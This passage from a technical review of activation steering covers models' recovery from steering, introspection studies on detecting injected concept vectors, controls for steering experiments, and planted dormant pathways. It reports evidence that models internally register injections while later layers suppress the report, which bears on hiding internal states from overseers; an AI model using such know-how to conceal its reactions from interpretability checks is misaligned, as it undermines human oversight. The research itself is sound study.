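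Selection may also explain some of the gap. A response counted as a recovery only if its last attempt was better than its first, so the 54.5 comes from continuations already selected for going well, while the matched continuations were not selected this way. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence for internal resistance. A cleaner test would keep the correction's exact words, recompute the earlier states with and without steering, and compare new steered continuations from each set of states.

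#### Features that contribute to recovery

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in recovery. They compared sparse-autoencoder features on questions paired with the right answers and with shuffled ones, and found 26 candidates. Setting these to zero during steering reduced recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8% of responses. Setting to zero 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the candidates gave 4.2%, not a significant change.

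The chosen features therefore contribute specifically to recovery, but most recoveries still happen without them. The test also doesn't show that the features respond to the steering vector, because removing features that help the model notice an irrelevant answer would produce the same result. About half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text. On 20 new prompts, removing all 26 lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with about 240 responses in each condition, the difference is only roughly three recoveries.

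So the restart itself needs nothing beyond the text. Whether the hidden states help the model to stay on topic afterwards is still uncertain.

### Whether models can detect an injected vector

A model can notice off-topic words in its output without noticing the vector that caused them. To test whether it notices the vector, researchers need to ask before the vector has changed any visible text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words by taking the hidden state after "Tell me about" and the word, then subtracting the average for other words.

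Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The production models made no false reports of an injection in 100 trials without a vector. In successful trials, the model reported an injection before naming the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

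Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers, which suggests that the vectors were not simply making the model say "yes" more often. Random vectors needed more strength and still led to detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

Lindsey also ran a test of the cache, placing an irrelevant word, such as "bread", in the model's answer and asking about it in the next turn. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector at positions before the word, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had intended the word. Injecting the vector into the later question had no similar effect. The visible text was the same in each case, so the model's account of its answer depended on earlier hidden states.

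#### Replications in open models

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues isolated the cache more strictly. They added the vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed a fixed first turn, removed it, and then asked the model about the injection. With a plain prompt, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt explained how earlier states could reach later tokens, these figures rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

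The result is sensitive to wording. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same explanation lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. In the Qwen model, answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted by up to 26 points, so some of the effect may be general uncertainty.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B could detect injections without false reports. This ability seems to depend heavily on training. Before chat training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In a family of OLMo models with public checkpoints, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's chat version raised detection further, perhaps because that version had learned to deny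 having thoughts.

*Steering Awareness* trained seven models to report injections and tested them on 121 new concepts. Detection had been 0–8% before training and rose to 43–95.5%. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, also named the concept 71% of the time. The table compares the main rates, though the prompts and scoring differ between studies:

| Study and model | Detection | False reports |
|---|---|---|
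| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, plain prompt | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same model, with an explanation | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same model, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| *Steering Awareness*, Qwen2.5 32B after training | 95.5% | 0% |

The trained detectors work on a narrower range of vectors than the last row suggests. In Gemma 2 9B, detection stayed high for vectors that pointed in much the same direction as the training vectors, even if a different method had produced them. Detection fell to 1% for vectors from principal component analysis, which pointed in different directions.

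In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate an injected concept. They kept the prompt fixed, injected the concept at one of ten marked tokens, and read the answer from the model's first output. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position in 44–66% of trials on average, compared with 10% by chance. They wrongly reported an injection in 11–37% of trials without one. The test used only concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse with typical concepts.

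Zou and colleagues traced the choice of position to one or two attention heads in each model. After an injection, these heads attended more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected this attention to another candidate position, that position became the most common answer. Locating a disturbance therefore clearly depends on where heads attend, unlike refusal steering, which hardly depended on it.

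#### What the models are detecting

A model that reports an injection may only be detecting that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that used the prompt instead of a vector to push the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with the topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had detected real injections, but they often reported injections in these trials too. When "manipulated prompt" was offered as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

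Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly argue that models can detect an anomaly without knowing its content. This claim may be too general, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could often recover which of nine concepts they had injected, although never "cats" or "bread". But information about a concept can persist in the hidden states without the model recognising it as an injection. The experiments establish that hidden disturbances can change a model's reports without passing through the text, but not that the model monitors its own states in any stronger sense.

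### When the behaviour is a reaction to the disturbance

If a model can respond to an injection because it is unusual, that response may explain part of the steered behaviour. For example, an unusual hidden state might make a model write more cautiously, and a judge might score its stiff, careful prose as formal. The effect claim would still be true, because adding $v$ did make the reply more formal. But the reply would be more formal because the model responded to a disturbance, and the component along $v$ might play no part in how formal its ordinary replies are.

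Models rarely seem to react openly to everyday steering. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 steered answers suggested that it had recognised an injection. However, a model can react without showing it in its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-Coder 32B a few layers before the output. They found "yes" probabilities near 100% after an injection, but the last layers sharply reduced them.

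Detecting a steering vector doesn't necessarily make a model resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, vectors that pushed models towards wrong answers succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the models were trained to detect steering. This was partly because the original models often wrote nonsense under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also damaged other abilities, so the result doesn't show that noticing a vector makes a model easier to steer.

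Besides heads that select a position, Zou and colleagues found a group of 32 heads in each model that influence whether it reports an injection at all. Holding such heads at their unsteered outputs while leaving $v$ in place would directly test whether the steered behaviour depends on the same components as the report. If the replies became less formal, part of their formality probably came from a reaction to being steered.

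## Controls for strength, side effects and chance directions

Running a model with and without $\alpha v$ establishes that the vector changed the output. It doesn't establish that the change depends on $v$ in particular. Perhaps any vector of that length would have done the same. Each of these controls removes one such rival explanation:

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same size | Any push of this size changes the score |
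| Vectors for unrelated concepts | Any direction that matters to the model changes the score |
| $-v$ in place of $v$ | The score responds to being disturbed, whichever way the push points |
| A range of strengths | The effect appears only at one setting, or only once the text breaks down |
| New prompts | The chosen layer and strength suit the test prompts by luck |
| A limit on damage to other abilities | The model shows the behaviour because it can no longer do much else |
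| A check that some intervention works at this site | After a null result: nothing done there could have changed the output |

### Random, reversed and shuffled vectors

The usual first control is a random vector with the same norm as $\alpha v$. *Angular Steering*, which rotates hidden states within a plane, tested planes spanned by two random directions. Five of six models showed little or no effect, and the sixth changed erratically.

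This test is easy to pass. A fairer version, as in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, matches each random vector to $v$ by its side effect on unrelated text. Even then, a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to $v$, so the test only compares $v$ with directions unrelated to it.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a mean-difference vector for reducing sycophancy in Qwen3 14B with 960 other directions, all scaled to the same side effect. The vector raised the logit of the wanted answer relative to the other answer by 4.23. The 320 fully random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, so about a quarter of the effect (26.5%) needed no particular direction, but none of them reached 4.23. Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect. A comparison with random vectors can therefore show that the direction matters,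 but not whether many other directions would work nearly as well.

Reversing the vector's sign is an easy additional control, because a general disturbance should move the score the same way for $v$ and $-v$. In Qwen3 14B the reversed vector lowered the score by 3.90, so most of the effect depended on direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a hallucination vector that failed this test. A judge model rated hallucination in open-ended answers at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so the vector may have been making the answers worse in general. The sycophancy vectors passed, with ratings of 1.35 for $-v$, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 for $v$.

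Reversing a vector's sign doesn't show whether it represents the intended property or a related one, though. A vector meant to reduce sycophancy might make the model contradict users whether or not they are right. To test this, Luo, Liang and Xuan wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They tested two models with two automatic scoring methods. Steering improved the scores for mistaken users in all four combinations, but lowered the scores for users who were right in three of them. In human ratings of free-form answers, however, DeepSeek-V2-Lite corrected mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, with no sign of doing worse when users were right, while Qwen3 14B hardly changed.

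#### Vectors for other concepts

A vector for an unrelated concept is a stricter comparison than a random vector, because the model's hidden states actually vary along its direction. Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards each of seven behaviours and measured the effect on the other six. At a relative strength of 0.2, the probability of the other behaviours' answers changed by an average of 0.036 at the most sensitive depth and 0.006 to 0.016 at other depths. The average change was 0.124 when the models were steered towards the measured behaviour itself, at strengths chosen for that behaviour.

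In *SteerCheck*, random mixtures of the eight directions in which hidden states varied most came closer to matching the anti-sycophancy vector's effect. One in twenty had at least 91% of that effect, but none equaled it. Some of the mixtures were partly aligned with the vector, so not all of them were unrelated controls.

#### Shuffled labels

Another control rebuilds the vector from the same examples after randomly swapping "positive" and "negative" within each pair. This keeps any quirk of the texts and the procedure but removes the concept. Or so one would hope. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the hidden states in pair $i$, and let $u$ be the direction of their mean. With random signs, the sum of $n$ differences has a component along $u$ that grows as $\sqrt{n}$, but its total length grows as $\sqrt{n}$ too. The cosine between the shuffled vector and the real one therefore has a typical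 size of about

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

however many pairs there are. If each difference has length 10 and a component of about 6 along $u$, then $A$ is 0.6, and many shuffled vectors will point largely along $v$ or $-v$.

Luo, Liang and Xuan predicted 0.61 for their data and measured 0.58. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, enough to fail the strict threshold the team had set in advance. But those four were near-copies of the real vector, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. I would not read such a failure as evidence against $v$ without seeing the cosines, which take no extra runs to compute.

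Raj's results show the same pattern. At 109 chosen settings, the average effect of all three kinds of control was close to zero. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the control effects at 96% of settings when the controls were random vectors of equal length, at 84% when they were random vectors with equal side effects, and at only 73% when they were shuffled vectors. Raj steered both towards and away from each behaviour, so a general drift in one direction would largely cancel in these averages. This may be why the random vectors look weaker here than in *SteerCheck*.

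### Why an effect can rise and then fall with strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, using a model simple enough to solve exactly, that for most individual tokens a real effect shouldn't grow steadily with $\alpha$.

Their model divides the vocabulary into groups of equal size, one per concept. Each context contains tokens from a single group, and a token is more probable after a context from its own group than after any other. The model has no layers or normalisation. Each context has its own freely trained vector $h$, which a matrix turns into logits. They also assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, so each logit equals the log of the token's true probability plus a constant.

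Suppose $v$ is the mean of $h$ over contexts with the concept minus its mean over contexts without it. Adding $\alpha v$ then gives

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of token $z$ after contexts with the concept minus its average after the others. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]$$

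As steering strength increases, a token gains probability while its $M$ is above the current average and loses probability once the average exceeds its $M$. The average keeps rising because steering moves probability to tokens with high $M$, so the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls.

For example, suppose a reply can open in four ways, and that $\alpha = 1$ turns the probabilities for casual emails into those for formal ones:

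| $\alpha$ | "Dear" | "Hello" | "Thanks" | "Hi" | "Dear" or "Hello" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 31% | 25% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 20% | 54% | 16% | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 54% | 44% | 2% | 0.2% | 98% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% |

"Thanks" is casual, but its probability rises at first because "Hi" loses so much. "Hello" eventually falls, even though it is formal, because "Dear" overtakes it. In this model $M$ is positive for every token of the target concept and never positive for other tokens, so off-target tokens always peak earlier. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep rising. The total probability of the target concept rises throughout, along an S-shaped curve.

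They also proved that the model's average error on its training text grows with $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is near zero. The effect on the concept grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so doubling a small $\alpha$ about doubles that effect and about quadruples the added error.

In a real transformer at very large $\alpha$, the most probable tokens are instead those with the largest logits in the limit described earlier, $\mathrm{norm}(v)W_U$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that these were generally the tokens with extreme values of $M$ when they steered at the last layer, but often weren't when they steered at middle layers.

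#### Tests on eleven models

The tests of these predictions used twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and medicine, and models ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. The plots show the eight tokens that were most probable at $\alpha = 200$. As $\alpha$ increased, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The plots are better evidence for this rise and fall than for the claim that off-target tokens peak first, because the tokens were selected for being probable under very strong steering and most were related to the concept. The average error on a million tokens of web text formed a U-shape around $\alpha = 0$, as predicted.

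The S-shaped curve for the whole concept was less consistent. At each strength, a judge model checked whether the concept appeared in 32 completions of each of 12 prompts. Some curves dipped in the middle, sometimes because punctuation became the most probable token. The curve for the "evil" vector in Gemma 3 1B had an early bump because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of the bump. The predictions were also less accurate for early layers.

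A curve that rises and then falls is therefore no evidence against a causal effect, because the effect is measured by comparing a stated strength with zero. If formality is higher at $\alpha = 2$ than at zero, the vector raised it, whatever happens at $\alpha = 10$. A fall at $\alpha = 10$ is also an effect of the vector. The curve does show that more of $v$ doesn't always produce more of the behaviour. It also means that a null result at a single strength is very weak evidence against an effect, since that strength may be past the peak.

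### How much steering a limit on damage allows

A researcher who sweeps $\alpha$ and reports the best value has used the test prompts to choose it. Raj avoided this by choosing the layer and strength on one set of questions and testing the same settings on another. The average gain was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second.

Damage was harder to control. For each model, behaviour and direction (56 combinations), Raj chose the strength with the largest gain that kept losses within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three tests of knowledge and reasoning: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. To qualify, a strength had to keep the lower end of the 95% interval within the limit on every test. Raj then repeated the check on new questions:

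| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Still changed the behaviour | Also stayed within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | not reported separately | 43 (76.8%) |

The 1-point result probably overstates the damage, as Raj acknowledges. If steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse, accuracy stays the same. But the interval still extends down to about −1.1 points, so a harmless vector can fail.

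The limits also protect only what the researcher measures. At the settings chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on the arithmetic test GSM8K fell by about 10 points on average and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Neither was among the three protected tests, which did not reveal these losses. The GSM8K figure is rough, because each setting had only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 losses were clear on their own.

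Some of this damage may be avoidable. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that typically only 1–5% of a mean-difference vector's squared length lies along directions in which small changes badly disrupt the model, and that removing this part makes the vector more robust.

### Steering towards the letter instead of the meaning

If a steering vector has learned the format of the prompts it was built from, testing it on new questions in the same format won't show this. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested for this problem on NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built their vectors from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector from taboo to expected might encode the judgement "expected" or just the letter C.

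They kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If C now means normal, a vector for the meaning should favour whichever letter stands for expected, while a vector for the letter should still favour C. These are the average shifts in log-probability across four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors:

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
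|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (as in construction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The original format could not distinguish between the two explanations, and the vector appeared highly effective. Under every other assignment of letters to options, the vector's effect followed the letter rather than the intended meaning, and in two cases it pushed away from that meaning. The letter effect was weaker but still present when the options were labelled X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, so the vectors partly encode "third label in the list". The row in which the option appeared did not cause the effect.

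When Gao and colleagues took the hidden states from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any options, the letter effect fell by 98%. The component in the directions that most affect the letters' logits accounted for 96% of the effect but only 15% of the vector's squared length.

I don't think this counts against steering vectors in general. Gao and colleagues gave each meaning the same letter in every construction prompt, so averaging could not cancel the effect of the letters. Varying which letter goes with each meaning, as Panickssery and colleagues did, should help. The result also varied. In a fuller test that changed letters, symbols and row order together, Qwen2.5 7B's answers followed meaning more than letters, and on another dataset of social judgements, so did the answers of the models as a group.

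Free-form responses don't use answer letters, and testing on them can give the opposite result to a multiple-choice test. Gao and colleagues retested published vectors on Llama 2. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but none they could detect on written ones. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made written answers more sycophantic.

### When a null result is uninterpretable

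All of these controls guard against seeing an effect of $v$ where there is none. A null result needs its own check, because steering can fail even when the model uses the information. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) includes such a check.

One experiment tested whether the candidate answer that a probe reads during a chain of thought controls what the model does next. The researchers steered Qwen3.5 4B at layer 20 by adding a vector 40% as long as the hidden state, in the direction that most raised the probe's score for a different candidate. They had decided in advance that the method must first pass a positive check, in which steering at the point where the model writes its final answer should change that answer.

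Steering the model as it wrote its answer changed none of 400 answers. The software was working, since steering elsewhere in the text changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, but the push was evidently too weak or in the wrong direction to affect the answer. Without this check, if steering in the middle of the reasoning had left the answer unchanged, the researchers might have concluded that the model does not use the information there. They would have got the same result if the model relied on it completely. They called the result "uninterpretable" and drew no conclusion about whether the information affects the answer.

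A cruder intervention at the same layer did work. It replaced the whole hidden state just before the model named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position and 0.3% with added noise of the same size. The layer can therefore influence the next name, so the steering failed because of its direction or strength.

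The statistical test also needs a positive control. Luo, Liang and Xuan's anti-sycophancy vector failed their full set of criteria, which could have meant that no vector would pass. They therefore applied an equally strict test to a vector that switches the model from English to French, and the vector passed in two models. Language is one of the easiest targets, though, so this doesn't show that the test would detect a subtler effect.

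### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average gain can hide many prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. If steering raises the score by 2 on 65 prompts and lowers it by 1 on 35, the average gain is 0.95, even though the score fell on over a third of the prompts. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reported early on that this happens often.

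Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured it for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each prompt $x$ they computed

$$\Delta m(x) = \left[\mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)\right]_{\text{steered}} - \left[\mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)\right]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ the one that doesn't. About a third of prompts had a negative $\Delta m$. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and 50% is roughly what one would expect from a vector that has nothing to do with it.

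More data won't necessarily fix this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same behaviours, found that a vector built from about 150 pairs usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the one built from 500, yet some of these stable vectors were still unreliable. Reliability depended more on whether the activation differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. When they did, steering was stronger and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer prompts. The steering vector is the mean of these differences, so it represents few of them well if they are scattered.

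Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better where the two classes overlapped less along $v$. They measured this by dividing the distance between the class means by the spread within each class. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the raw distance between the means did not predict success across 50 behaviours. The two results need not conflict, because the means can be far apart while the classes still overlap.

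When steering fails on a prompt, increasing its strength is a poor fix. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A multiplier of 8 steered nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that adding the formality vector after layer 16 makes a model's email replies more formal. The steps could be:

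1. Split the data by topic. Use 300 pairs of formal and casual messages to compute $v$, 100 emails to choose the strength, and 200 emails for the final test. Match the pairs for length.
2. Compute $v$ from each half of the pairs separately. If the two versions point in clearly different directions, collect more pairs or narrow the concept.
3. Check the site by adding a vector for French after layer 16. If replies stay in English at every reasonable strength, fix the set-up before testing formality.
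4. On the 100 emails, try relative strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 with both signs. Keep the strength with the largest gain in formality whose losses on knowledge, arithmetic and fluency stay within 3 points, then change nothing more.
5. On the 200 emails, run $v$, $-v$, 199 random vectors and vectors for several other traits. Scale each of the others to disturb neutral text as much as $v$ does.
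6. Score whole replies without showing the judge which vector produced them. Count contractions and formal greetings as well, so that the result doesn't rest on one judge.
7. Report the change for each email, not just the average.

The number of random vectors sets the smallest possible p-value. With $B$ of them, of which $k$ do at least as well as $v$, it is $(k + 1)/(B + 1)$, so 199 vectors allow a value of 0.005. The results might be:

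| Condition | Mean formality (0–10) | Emails that became less formal |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.0 | – |
| $v$ | 6.2 | 12% |
| $-v$ | 1.9 | 81% |
| Random vectors, average | 3.3 | 46% |
| Random vectors, highest of 199 | 3.9 | 38% |
| Vector for optimism | 3.2 | 47% |
| Vector for politeness | 4.6 | 27% |

The gain of 3.2 points is far larger than any random vector produced, and it reverses when the sign of $v$ is flipped. Disturbing the activations accounts for only about 0.3 points of it. The politeness vector produces half the gain, so the researcher should check its cosine with $v$ and test both vectors on replies that are formal but rude. Until then, the experiment supports only the claim that $v$, at this strength, tends to make replies to this kind of email sound more formal. About one reply in eight moved the wrong way.

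## Whether a steered model works through its ordinary mechanism

The formality vector in that protocol could pass every control and the natural-use claim could still be false. The objection has three steps:

1. Adding $\alpha v$ can put the model in a state it never reaches by itself.
2. Such a state can activate neurons or attention heads that are silent on ordinary text.
3. The steered behaviour may therefore come from a mechanism that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

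The effect claim survives this objection. Whether the natural-use claim does depends on how often the first two steps happen together.

### How often interventions produce unnatural states

Interventions often move a model's internal states away from those it produces naturally. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the states that three common methods produce with the natural states they are meant to imitate. One method, which they tested in Llama 3 8B, was adding a mean-difference vector. They measured the differences using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one set of points into another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other.

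Even an edit that uses only natural values can produce an unnatural state. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinates avoid this problem. Swapping $h \cdot v$ between two real prompts carries the same risk.

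An unnatural state need not matter, however. If the next operation multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, and the change $d$ satisfies $Wd = 0$, then the result is the same, because $W(h + d) = Wh$. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, moving it from 0.5 to 3 changes nothing. Grant and colleagues argue that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. If steering switches on a normally silent neuron, that is a problem for somebody who wants to explain the model's ordinary behaviour, but not for somebody who only wants to control it.

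### A mean-difference vector that switches on a silent neuron

Grant and colleagues illustrate the second step with a small network. It has a four-number hidden state and three neurons:

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers A if the neurons' sum is positive and B if it is zero. Inputs of class A produce the states $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and inputs of class B produce $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. Subtracting the mean B state from the mean A state gives $v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

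| State | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state plus $v$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state plus $v$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering works on both B states. In the first, it works only through $n_3$, which never fires on a natural input. In the second, it works through $n_1$, which takes the same value as on a natural A input. So the same vector at the same strength can work through the ordinary mechanism on one prompt and through an artificial one on another.

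Grant and colleagues also move the first steered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The answer no longer changes to A, and they take this to confirm that the effect came from the unnatural part of the state. But the same move removes the effect in the second case, where the ordinary neuron was responsible, so losing the effect this way is not enough to identify a silent pathway.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

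*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can go wrong even in a linear network. Its example turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first coordinate varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always zero, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

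Replacing the component along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ for an input of 1 with the component for an input of 5 adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the state $(1, 0, 1)$, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of 5. One would expect this output if $v$ carried the input to the output, but neither of its coordinates normally does. The output changes because the swap uses the difference in the disconnected first coordinate to set a value in the second, which is normally dormant but can affect the output.

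In additive steering, the researcher chooses the size of the push, so a disconnected coordinate does not determine it. A mean-difference vector also has almost no component along a dormant direction, because the two class means are equal along that direction. In this network, the vector points along $(1, 0, 1)$ and works through the third coordinate. The construction therefore casts more doubt on trained vectors, and on the swaps researchers use to test whether a model ordinarily uses a direction, than on mean-difference steering.

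Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. Their task gives the model a sentence that names two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

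They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that swapping the component along it changes the answer as intended. They trained one direction inside the feed-forward block and one in the residual stream after it. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions inside the block are disconnected from its output, because the output has only 768 numbers.

| What they swapped | Fall in the logit gap between the names | Answers flipped |
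|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-copying heads' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name. Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated most of the effect of the direction in the feed-forward block, but almost none of the effect of the one in the residual stream.

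Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Natural states vary in directions that have no effect on later layers, so even a direction that correctly describes the mechanism can have a disconnected part. They apply the test to the third coordinate of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the intended change.

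That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their tests, makes the swap give the full output of 5. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes the test too, because the network's output depends on only one direction. The example is too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two directions artificial in this network, since rotating its hidden coordinates exchanges their roles.

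Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They interpret a flip rate of about 4% as a failure to find anything, and point out that the logit gap can halve without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues reasonably reply that several components usually share a task, so one that halves the gap is important. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which raises the risk of overfitting.

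The best evidence for a dormant pathway in GPT-2 comes from replacing the feed-forward block's whole activation, which doesn't depend on the disputed test. If the block carried the signal, this replacement should have moved the model towards the other name, but it moved the model slightly away from it. The block could instead contain two signals that normally cancel, with swapping a single direction changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they could find similar directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

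They recommend running such searches in the residual stream, where no earlier component at that position can bypass the edit. Researchers usually add steering vectors there too, but they can still push the state too far.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got round this by building hidden pathways into GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each planted unit computes

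$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the normalised input to a later feed-forward block and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all those prompts, and the model's answers to them don't change. If the largest natural value is 3 and $b$ is 3.2, an intervention that raises $u \cdot x$ to 4 gives an activation of 0.8, which pushes the model towards one of the answers.

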